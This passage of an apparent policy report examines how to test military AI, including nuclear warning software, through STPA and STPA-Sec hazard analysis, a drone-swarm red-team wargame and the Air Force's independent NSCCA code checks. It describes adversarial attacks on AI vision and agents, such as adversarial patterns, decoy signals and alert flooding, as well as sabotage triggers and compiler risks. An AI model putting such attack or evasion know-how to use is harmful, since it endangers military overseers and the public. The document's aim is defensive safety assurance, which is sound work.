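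Model-level testing still has two advantages. The first is that one model may serve hundreds of uses. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil programme, for example, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. A fault in a model is relevant to everyone who uses it, whereas a review of design assumptions has to start afresh for each use. The second is that a bad output is hard to dismiss. Central Command's planners could acknowledge an alternative scenario and carry on, but a developer who sees the model invent a missile brigade has to explain the error.

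Such tests also measure how often models make errors. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented facts up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, and its results do not describe current models. But testers can rerun it on each new model, which matters to a military that wants to change models every few weeks.

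Majumdar and colleagues want both kinds of work, with each informing the other, which seems right. A design critic who knows how often a model invents military units can estimate how many would reach a target list in a busy week, and whether the staff could catch them. Without that error rate the critic would be guessing, but the rate alone doesn't show whether anyone checks the list.

### What the rules require

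The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The weapon needs a further approval before use in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Since the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

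This approval requirement can stop a deployment, but it applies to weapons, and software that proposes targets to a human is not obviously a weapon. A command could therefore install target-ranking software without the approvals an autonomous drone would need, although the software might affect far more strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no AI-specific testing protocols, though the Pentagon's test office issued a separate manual on testing AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, in December 2024.

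In January 2026 the pressure shifted towards speed, when a memorandum by Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also requires suppliers and the department to work fast enough for the military to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Kane and Chaudhry describe the 30-day goal as a mandate to deploy. The memorandum's wording is a little weaker, since it calls for the ability to deploy in that time, but the distinction will matter little to a supplier that wants the contract.

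In principle, the board's power could extend to Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy and not law. The memorandum does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, but the two processes involve some of the same officials. The under secretary who sets up the board is one of the officials who must approve new autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary, who can waive the directive, receives monthly reports on how fast the AI projects are moving. This overlap could matter even if neither official neglects safety, because the regular reports concern speed and impact.

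In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to carry out "rigorous" testing. It also calls for an AI test range, if money is available. Kane and Chaudhry note that it does not say which office is responsible for making sure the AI is reliable and controllable, and that it directs no funding to that work. It does require the agencies to produce standard test methods and a new version of Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new version.

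The schedules show the imbalance. The last three dates in the table come from the 2026 act.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 30 days after a model's public release | Ability to deploy it across the military |
| Early September 2026 | Updated Directive 3000.09 |
| Early October 2026 | Standard methods for testing AI used in national security |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress on advanced AI, including a policy for evaluating it |
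| 1 June 2027 | Standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models |
| 1 January 2028 | Completed assessments of major AI systems |

A model released in January 2026 could be in use for almost two years before the assessment deadline, by which time its successors would probably have replaced it. The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this could leave out powerful systems with few users. Software in a missile-warning centre might well be such a system.

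Meanwhile, the office best placed to insist on testing has shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The stated reason was that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed deployment. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the GAO. The space and strategic warfare group fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, for several reasons. The GAO found that the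 changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

Congress has considered proposals to strengthen testing and to speed up deployment. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, with criteria for testing, and make the test office responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive adversaries. The administration had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026),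 which was still a bill, has sections on the test office's deputy directors, a repository for test data and an alternative testing route for some programmes.

Public rules for AI in NC3 are even sparser. Guidance accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists workshop's finding that the US had no guidance or metrics for AI in NC3 was therefore slightly too strong even in February 2025. But the guidance set no test that warning or planning software had to pass, and NSPM-11 has since cancelled both it and the memorandum. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not restrict its use in nuclear targeting.

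So the gap the workshop identified still seems open, at least in public. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, and either could contain nuclear rules. The workshop noted that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI, so officials could still write the criteria before the replacements arrive. It also wanted them to compare each AI proposal with simpler ways to gain the same benefit, such as changing doctrine. That comparison is a typical task for a red team at inception.

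British policy focuses on accountability. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including software that is not a weapon, so it would cover the target-ranking example. JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to more senior levels. It sets no 30-day deadline. The responsible officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and is therefore less independent than the American doctrine note recommends. JSP 936 is also ministry policy rather than legislation.

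### Speed and a binding gate

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War also plans to have operators try a tool, report back within days and get a better version. The argument for speed is serious because operators find faults that testers never think of, and slow approval can keep a bad old model in service after a better one is available. Safety measures can be delayed too. NORAD's staff had asked for separate test computers but got them only after the 1979 alarm. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

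But learning by use works only when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive, as with software that drafts supply requests. A false attack warning during a crisis might happen once in decades, and feedback within days would come too late. Deploying a model quickly can also discourage its use. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will avoid a model if nobody has mapped its failures. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that testing rules were not the only thing slowing it down.

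The argument for a binding gate rests largely on what happened without one. Central Command's planners could set the red team aside, and the Army kept Patriot in service after exercises had shown the identification problem. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials similarly said that cuts to the test office might get weapons to the field faster, but without independent oversight. In a race, any delay looks unacceptable to the person responsible for the schedule, so someone else must be able to impose it.

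Requiring a red team's approval before deployment creates its own problems. Testers do not suffer the consequences of going without the system, so they may keep asking for more trials. Developers may describe a product as decision support to avoid a review meant for weapons. If every new version of a model needs full approval, even urgent repairs have to wait for it.

These objections are weaker against a gate that covers only a short list of uses, such as attack warning, target selection and the transmission of orders, however the software is labelled, than against a single gate for all military AI. The testers could have a deadline for reporting, and small repairs could go through a shorter check. A senior official outside the programme could overrule the testers, but only in writing and with notice to Congress, as now happens when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon.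 That official would also formally accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after known errors are fixed.

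## Challenging the design assumptions

A red team that joins a project at the start has no system to attack yet, but it can study the proposal and diagrams and question the people who drew them. That can be enough to find some catastrophic errors. For example, the danger of running tests on NORAD's live computers was visible on paper before 1979.

In an invented example, a warning centre plans to install an AI model that combines sensor data and gives the duty officer a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that a missile attack is under way. Two infrared satellites watch for launches, and ground radars can detect the missiles several minutes later. Under written procedures, the officer puts the bombers on alert when the score reaches 90.

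### Assumption lists and pre-mortems

The simplest way to challenge this design is to write down everything that has to be true for it to work. Designers seldom have a full list, because an assumption that everyone in the office shares doesn't look like an assumption. An outsider can build one by going through the requirements and asking of each how the system could meet it and still cause a disaster. For the warning model, the list might begin like this:

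| Assumption | If it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The two satellites make mistakes independently | One cause can fool both, and the model counts it twice | Compare the dates of past false detections |
| All the data come from live sensors | An exercise produces a high score | Trace every input, including those for tests and repairs |
| Simulated attacks resemble a real one | A real attack of an unfamiliar kind gets a low score | Ask who wrote the simulations and what they left out |
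| A score of 90 always means the same thing | After an update, harmless events reach 90 more often | Rerun old recordings on every new version |
| The officer treats the score as one piece of evidence | The officer acts on the number alone | Watch officers use it under time pressure |

A list of 200 assumptions is easy to ignore, so the team has to pick out the few whose failure would be catastrophic and hard to notice in time. Each of those needs a named person who will check it again when the system changes. Otherwise the planners can agree that an assumption might be wrong and carry on anyway, as they did at Central Command.

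The first assumption to challenge is that the warning centre needs AI at all. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects it in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She credits the safety record of nuclear command to simple designs that kept software out of critical functions. She argues that AI should be prohibited in NC3 because nobody can provide adequate assurance that it will behave safely, and she thinks the job almost never requires it. Her argument doesn't compare particular uses of AI, and it is stronger against a trained model than against rule-based software. A red team should still be free to reach her conclusion.

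In a pre-mortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader tells the group to suppose that the system went into service and caused a disaster a year later. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why it happened. They then read out their reasons in turn until nobody has a new one, and the group decides which to act on. In the warning example, an operator might write that crews stopped believing the score after a month of false alarms. A maintenance engineer might write that one satellite was out of service and nobody had told the duty officer.

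A pre-mortem makes it easier to voice doubts because it asks people to suppose that the failure has already happened. An engineer who questions a popular project can look disloyal, but here the leader has asked for doubts. That matters in this field because someone had noticed the weakness before several of the accidents. An hour with the right people may be the easiest way to get such a worry recorded.

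Both methods depend on what the participants happen to think of, and neither has a natural stopping point. A group of satellite engineers may list 30 ways a satellite could fail and no ways a procedure could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes much longer, but the team follows a fixed series of steps that covers the whole system, including its people.

### Starting from the losses

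Leveson developed STPA because engineers usually look for a broken part, but many accidents happen without one. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a Navy pilot who was helping to ferry missiles and followed orders to carry out a test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software substituted a live missile, as it was designed to do, and fired it.

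Analysts using STPA therefore begin with the outcomes they want to prevent, which they call losses, and leave the causes until last. The warning centre might name three:

- mass death from a nuclear strike that leaders order on a false warning;
- mass death or the destruction of the bombers because nobody recognised a real attack;
- war that begins because an opponent sees an alert and takes it for preparation to strike.

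The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power station, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, the warning centre can't control how nervous an opponent is, but it can control whether its own forces go on alert for no reason. Two hazards are enough here: the bombers are on alert when no attack is under way, or they are not on alert when one is.

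At this stage analysts avoid mentioning components. If they wrote "a satellite reports a false launch", they would spend the rest of the analysis on satellites. They also restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the bombers must not go on alert unless an attack is under way". They add another constraint in case prevention fails, such as "if the bombers go on alert by mistake, someone must notice and recall them before an opponent reacts".

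Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 would catch more real attacks but cause more false alerts. Listing both missed attacks and false alerts as hazards at the start makes it harder for a designer to fix one problem by quietly worsening the other.

### Drawing who controls what

The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of authority with the most senior controller at the top. Commands go down, and information about their effects, called feedback, comes back up. At the warning centre, the duty officer is below the senior commanders, the bomber crews and the AI model are below the officer, and the sensors are below the model. The officer can order the crews to go on alert and tell the model to ignore a sensor that is under repair. The confidence score travels up the structure, so it counts as feedback.

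Every controller acts on a picture of what is happening, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The duty officer's might be "missiles are on their way", while the software's might be a list of objects with positions and speeds. Many accidents happen when the process model doesn't match reality, and analysts spend much of the later analysis working out how that could happen. An arrow on the diagram means only that a command or report can be sent, so the analysts must also ask what happens if it doesn't arrive or if nobody obeys the command.

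Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. Here the duty officer has the authority to alert the bombers but receives only one number about the attack, and no arrow runs from the sensors to the officer. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could reject the false warning partly because some sensors sent them data directly. The proposed design would remove that check, even if the proposal doesn't mention it.

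### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step the analysts take each command and ask when it could lead to a hazard. They call the result an unsafe control action. It can take four forms, which look like this for the order to put the bombers on alert:

| Form | In the warning example |
|---|---|
| Someone needs to give the command and doesn't | The officer does not order the alert while an attack is under way |
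| Giving the command causes the hazard | The officer orders the alert when no attack is under way |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer orders the alert when the missiles are too close for the bombers to escape |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The officer ends the alert while missiles are still on the way, or keeps it going after finding that there are none |

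The last form applies only to commands that continue over time, such as an alert. A single message, such as an order to fire, has no duration, although it can still come at the wrong moment.

Each entry has to give the true circumstances ("when no attack is under way"), not the controller's belief about them ("when the officer wrongly believes that missiles are coming"). A mistaken belief is one possible cause, and naming it now would hide the others. The analysts also can't drop an entry just because a safeguard exists. STPA considers the worst case, in which, for example, senior commanders don't spot and cancel a false alert.

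Leveson and Thomas say that the four forms provably cover every way a command can be wrong. But the circumstances in which it can be wrong are open-ended, and analysts who don't think of an exercise, an eclipse or a satellite under repair will leave them out of the table.

Each entry then becomes a rule for the controller. For example, the duty officer must not order an alert when no attack is under way. An officer who has only a score to go on cannot follow that rule, so the design needs to provide another source of information, even before anyone asks why the score might be wrong.

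### A false alert with no broken part

The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe control action to scenarios that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas list causes for the analysts to check. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule or receive an unsafe command from another controller. Its picture of the situation may also be wrong because information was false, late, misread or missing. Other scenarios involve good commands that go wrong on the way, such as an alert order that never reaches the crews.

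Suppose the officer orders an alert when there is no attack, because the score was 99 and the procedure is to act at 90 or above. A red team would still need to find out why the score was 99.

The specification allows each satellite to mistake something else for a launch in one observation period out of 1,000, and requires it to detect 95 percent of real attacks. The designers also assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack in any one period. When both satellites report a launch, the model compares two explanations:

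- a real attack that both satellites detect: 1/10,000 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.00009;
- no attack and two separate mistakes: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or about 0.000001.

Multiplying the two error rates makes the attack about 90 times as likely as a double mistake, which gives a score of 99. But multiplying them is correct only if the satellites make mistakes independently. Suppose most mistakes come from sunlight on high clouds, and when one satellite makes a mistake, the other makes the same one half the time. The chance of a double mistake is then 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 0.0005. This makes a double mistake more than five times as likely as the attack, so the score should have been 15.

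Every component would have passed its own test. Each satellite stayed within its permitted error rate, the model did the specified calculation correctly, the display showed the result, and the officer followed the procedure. The fault is the assumption that the satellites' errors are independent, which isn't part of any component. Sunlight is a realistic cause of such errors, since it caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

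A model that learns from examples may contain no formula that treats the satellites' errors as independent, so nobody could find that assumption by reading the model. But if the engineers trained it on simulated data, and the simulator generated each satellite's errors separately, the model would have learned to treat two satellites' reports as independent evidence. To find the assumption, a red team would have to ask how the simulator generated the errors.

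The same diagram suggests a second scenario. Several minutes after the supposed launch, the radars should be able to detect the missiles, and the score is still 99. The radar that covers that direction is under repair, and the model is specified to leave out missing sensors, so the score does not change. The officer knows that the model combines satellite and radar data, and takes the steady score as confirmation from the radar. Again nothing has broken, but the system was not designed to show the officer which sensors had contributed to the score.

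In response to these scenarios, the designers could have the display show each sensor's report separately and list any sensors that are missing. They could also prevent the model from counting two reports as separate evidence when one natural cause could produce both. Making the officer wait for radar would prevent the first false alert, but it would take minutes and make a late response to a real attack more likely, so someone senior has to choose. Testers can also add a case they might never have written otherwise, using recordings of sunlight that caused false detections on both satellites at once.

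### STPA in missile defence

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to analyse the hazard of an accidental interceptor launch by the national missile defence system shortly before the system's deployment. The system combined radars, satellites and interceptors from separate programmes, each of which had done its own safety work. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the work through a fictional interceptor system similar to the real programmes.

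The "fire enable" command makes a launch station ready to accept launch instructions. The specification required the fire-control computer to send it when an operator had declared weapons free and the system was following at least one active track, but it defined an active track less clearly. The analysts interviewed the developers and learned that operators could choose the rules for retiring old tracks and could switch them all off. With the rules off, a track would stay active after its missile had gone. If an operator then entered "weapons free" by mistake, the launch station would become ready to fire with no target.

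A second scenario resembles NORAD's false alarm of 1979. Staff regularly tested the system with a simulator in place of the interceptor. When they reconnected a live interceptor, a test command could reach the live launch station in the moment before the station notified the fire-control computer. Neither scenario involved a component failure. Leveson's essay adds a case in which the system sends a command to enable firing, then identifies the target as friendly and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel by different channels, and if they arrive in reverse order, the launch station remains ready to fire.

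These cases show where the analysts had to look, but they can't show how many real faults the agency found because the system is fictional. The analysts could not have found the problem with active tracks from the documents alone, so a red team with the specification but no access to the developers could easily have missed it.

### Adding an enemy

STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attack. The losses, hazards, diagram and unsafe control actions stay the same. When the analysts build scenarios, they also ask how an adversary could forge, alter, block, delay or read each command and piece of feedback. In the warning example, an enemy might imitate the heat of a launch or delay the radar reports. It might also cause repeated false alarms until the officers stopped believing the score, and then attack.

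*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with goals and losses in its plan to protect an AI data centre against a hostile state. Most security work starts instead with a list of threats and tries to keep intruders out. Leveson's reason for starting with losses is that an enemy will get in sooner or later, so engineers should design the system to prevent serious harm even then. An operator may issue a launch command by mistake or because an intruder tricked them into it, and the same safeguard can stop the launch in both cases.

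Many safeguards against accidental false alarms also help against deliberate deception, but not all do. Showing each sensor's reading separately helps the duty officer whether sunlight or an enemy caused the false report. A second satellite in a different orbit protects well against sunlight, which will rarely cause false readings on both. But an enemy who knows about the second satellite will try to deceive both at once, and an error rate measured in peacetime is little help in predicting how often that would work.

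Analysts have only recently begun to use the approach on AI. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (2025) dealt with AI that functions correctly but still causes harm, for example through unclear interfaces or inadequate feedback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI models and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A warning centre that followed this constraint would have to repeat part of its analysis with every model update.

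### The drone-swarm exercise

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried the method on both sides of a wargame. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) presented the results in March in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. In the scenario, one operator supervised a swarm of drones guarding a military base's perimeter. The operator told an AI agent what to achieve, and the agent sent missions to the drones' flight-control system. A computer-vision model searched the sensor data for intruders, and alerts went back to the operator.

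The blue team knew the system's design. It used ordinary STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences, favouring those that would work against several attacks. The red team had only black-box knowledge, meaning it knew what the system was for but not how it worked inside.

Red therefore changed the method and began by choosing which losses an attacker would want to cause. Since it couldn't draw blue's control structure, it worked out five responsibilities that any system of this kind would have: plan the mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise things worth reporting. Blue's design turned out to include all five. Red derived unsafe control actions and attacks from these responsibilities. It preferred attacks that would work on many possible designs, and noted what it would need to find out by reconnaissance before carrying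 them out.

The teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death and injury first, while red put the loss of sensitive information first and death and injury third. They also listed mostly the same hazards, but blue missed the possibility that a drone might become uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail, all meant to stop the drones from raising an alert about an intruder. In the first, the attackers disguised themselves as friendly troops. It failed because blue's defences included tags that identified its own forces. The second used visual patterns that confuse image-recognition models. Blue had considered defences against these, but nobody could say without a physical trial whether they would work. The third used ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from the real intruders. It succeeded because the designers had made the drones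 investigate such signals automatically, and blue had no defence against this.

Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Ten attacks counted as at least partly successful.

One exercise showed that a team without the design documents can find attacks that a team with them missed, even when both use a version of the same method. Designers who have done their own STPA therefore still have reason to bring in a second team. Besides attacks on the models, the red team's list included draining the drones' batteries, jamming their radio links and flooding the operator with alerts.

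The exercise is much weaker evidence that STPA-Sec works better than another method or no method, because no other pair of teams tackled the same swarm without it. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables blue teams to anticipate attacks, but the blue team in this exercise missed more than half of them, and there is no way to tell whether it would have missed more without STPA-Sec.

The success figures are also judgements. Nobody flew the drones, and other judges might have scored the attacks differently. The totals don't show how many of the 11 surprises were among the 10 successes, which is the number a commander would care about most. They also don't show how many possible attacks neither team thought of.

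### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Most safety engineers use older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the components, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences up through the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as a false alert, and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join the failures with "and" and "or", which lets them calculate the probability of the event.

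Both methods could easily miss the sunlight in the warning system example. An engineer doing FMEA might list a false detection by one satellite and mark its effect as minor because the other satellite wouldn't confirm it. A fault tree would join the two false detections with "and". If the analyst multiplied the permitted error rates, the chance of both occurring would come out as 1 in a million for each observation period, when the true figure in the example is 1 in 2,000. The result would look like a finding, but it would only repeat the designers' assumption that the errors are independent. Fault trees can include a shared cause, and a good analyst would look for one, but the method doesn't lead the analyst to sunlight. Pereira and colleagues criticize fault trees in general because what goes into the boxes depends entirely on the analyst's experience and insight.

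FMEA is better than STPA at finding component failures. A single failed chip caused the false warnings of June 1980. A team using STPA might have written "the line sends a false missile count" without examining the chip, whereas an engineer who had to list every component would have reached it. STPA also produces no probabilities, which is awkward for an official who has to accept the residual risk. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random, so assigning them a probability is misleading. The one-in-a-million figure is an example of the kind of probability they warn against.

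Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so comparisons by other people are stronger evidence. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A comparison of four methods on automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in each, and researchers working on maritime systems recommended using STPA and FMEA together. None of these systems was a warning centre, but the advice to combine methods suits a warning centre because it has both old hardware and complicated software.

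### How much depends on the analysts

One objection to STPA is that it only moves the guesswork, because analysts still have to draw the diagram, choose the circumstances and imagine the causes, and a different team might produce a different list. Pereira and colleagues answer that the worksheets prompt the analyst at every step and that the work has a definite end, which comes when the team has examined every command. These features improve on starting from a blank page, but they cover only the commands on the diagram. A team that left out the simulator or the repair crew would finish the analysis without having examined either.

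The evidence mostly supports the objection. Human-factors researchers who tested STPA and two similar methods found that STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate agreement, both with a reference analysis and when the same people repeated an analysis. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, the team also ranked scenarios partly by the department's recent experience and acknowledged that the ranking was subjective. A warning centre that ranked scenarios this way would probably concentrate on its most recent false alarm.

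*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, by the handbook's co-author John Thomas (2025), proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios built in the final step. The structure is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

Using more analysts may help more than improving the form. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied a related method and found that individuals did poorly, but that validity improved significantly when the individuals' analyses were pooled. Experts also found some of the apparent false alarms credible when they reviewed them. The result may not fully apply to STPA, but it suggests that the warning centre should have an operator, a satellite engineer and an outsider each write scenarios alone before comparing them. That multiplies the work on an analysis that can already take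 a long time, so a small team might have to use several analysts only for the few commands that could lead to mass death.

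## Independent attack on the logic of nuclear weapon software

A programmer can turn a safe design into unsafe code, either by mistake or on purpose. The US Air Force therefore has an outside group attack the code of software that could set off a nuclear weapon. The strictest form of this is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). Its rules are in a 60-page public manual, the Department of the Air Force's DAFMAN 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022). The manual describes the procedure but gives no results, so the public can judge the method much better than how well it has worked.

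### Software that can reach the weapon

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. "Software" includes logic built into chips, as well as configuration and data files that affect how the weapon system behaves, because changing a number in a file can do as much harm as changing a line of code. The manual also covers some test equipment, which might otherwise send a real signal during a check.

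Most of the rules concern critical signals, which are actions or messages that deliberately help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again.

| Critical signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Enters the code that permits use of the weapon |
| Prearm | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | Ignites the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
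| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that its fuze can fire it |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target's location before the fuze can work, and protects the target data |
| Safing command | Puts the weapon in a state in which the final step cannot detonate it |

A critical signal begins with an authorised person's deliberate action and ends with an effect on the weapon. The programme office must trace this path and list every component along it. A component needs the strictest check if it can interpret the signal or alter it harmfully. A device that only converts an encrypted prearm message from one digital format to another can do neither, provided the receiver would notice any corruption.

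One rule in the manual addresses the kind of fault that struck NORAD in June 1980, when zeros in a routine message turned into twos. In binary, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit. The rule requires the bit patterns for critical signals to differ enough that changing two bits never turns one valid value into another. But it protects commands to the weapon, so it does not cover attack warnings.

The manual also defines safety narrowly. It counts a failure to cancel a command as a safety problem, but a launch command that fails to get through is generally a reliability problem. NSCCA therefore tests mainly the "never" half of the always/never rule, and a clean result is little evidence that the weapon would work when the President ordered its use.

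### Showing that nothing else can happen

The checkers turn the safety requirements that apply to the system into broad goals called nuclear safety objectives. They then break these objectives down into nuclear safety requirements, which are specific enough to check, and use those to write test procedures and build tools. They also have to show that every original requirement has led to an objective and that every objective comes from an original requirement.

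A hypothetical program on a bomber might combine readings from an inertial sensor and a radar to confirm the target's location. According to the manual, software of this kind would most likely need an NSCCA. One objective might be to prevent the bomb from arming if a fault has corrupted the aircraft's position data. To meet that objective, the program might be required to treat the position as invalid after a restart until both instruments have supplied new data. The checkers could then restart the program at moments likely to expose errors and see whether arming stays blocked.

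Those tests show that a safeguard works, but not that the program has no other way to report a valid position. For example, a programmer might have left in a maintenance mode that skips the check. Of the manual's three levels of verification, only NSCCA fully addresses this possibility.

| Verification | Question it answers | Who does it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Has an update disturbed the critical signals? | The developer, or a group the programme office names | Updated software that connects to nuclear critical software |
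| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) | Does the software meet the safety requirements? | An independent organisation | Software that carries target data; some navigation and test software |
| NSCCA | Does it meet them, and do nothing else that could violate nuclear safety? | An independent organisation, with extra protection against sabotage | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does |

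Testing every possible input is impractical even for a small program. *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) gives the example of a program with four 32-bit variables. These can take 2^128 combinations of values, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 10^28 years.

The checkers therefore read the source code as well as running it. The manual lets them use design documents but not rely on them alone. Several rules make the code easier to read. The lowest-level parts that send a critical signal may do nothing else, and the program may not contain unused code. To look for unused code, engineers record which lines run during their tests. A line that never ran may be a harmless leftover, or it may be code that runs only under a condition nobody tested, which is where a saboteur would hide a trigger. The manual also recommends fuzzing, which means running a program with many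 unusual inputs.

Epifanovskaya wants designers to go further and write weapon software that mathematicians can analyse. She argues that ordinary testing can't support the US standard for nuclear weapons, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear yield under routine conditions. In model checking, engineers describe the program and its safety conditions mathematically, and a tool searches for any state that breaks a condition. The Air Force manual does not require such proofs. They would be stronger evidence than a sample of tests, but they cover only the conditions that someone has written down. If engineers had modelled NORAD's software on the assumption that all data came from sensors, they would have missed the 1979 false alarm.

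Pentagon standards call for measures to "prevent" unauthorised or inadvertent launch, but the *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event and adds that this does not imply absolute assurance.

### Keeping the checkers independent

NSCCA looks for deliberate harm as well as mistakes, so the checkers can't assume that the developers are honest. The manual requires the two groups to have separate management, funding and technical work. They must not belong to the same company or government organisation. If both are in the government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency.

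The developers also may not add a former checker to their team for three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer, because a former checker would know which tests the software has to pass. The former checker may still work for the same contractor on another project. Everyone on the checking team signs an agreement not to disclose its methods.

The checkers have to write their own tests for sabotage and unintended actions before they see any of the developers' tests. Otherwise they might inherit the developers' blind spots, or test only where a saboteur expected them to look. They also get their software tools from the original suppliers rather than the developers.

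At the end, the checkers rebuild the program from the source code they have examined and compare it, bit for bit, with the version the developers delivered. A difference could mean that someone changed the program after the audit, or that the delivered version came from other code. But the two groups are supposed to use the same compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program the machine can run. If the supplier's compiler has a fault or a hidden addition, both versions could contain the same harmful instructions and still match. Under the manual, developers are supposed to reduce this risk by buying such tools in ways that don't reveal their use in a nuclear weapon system.

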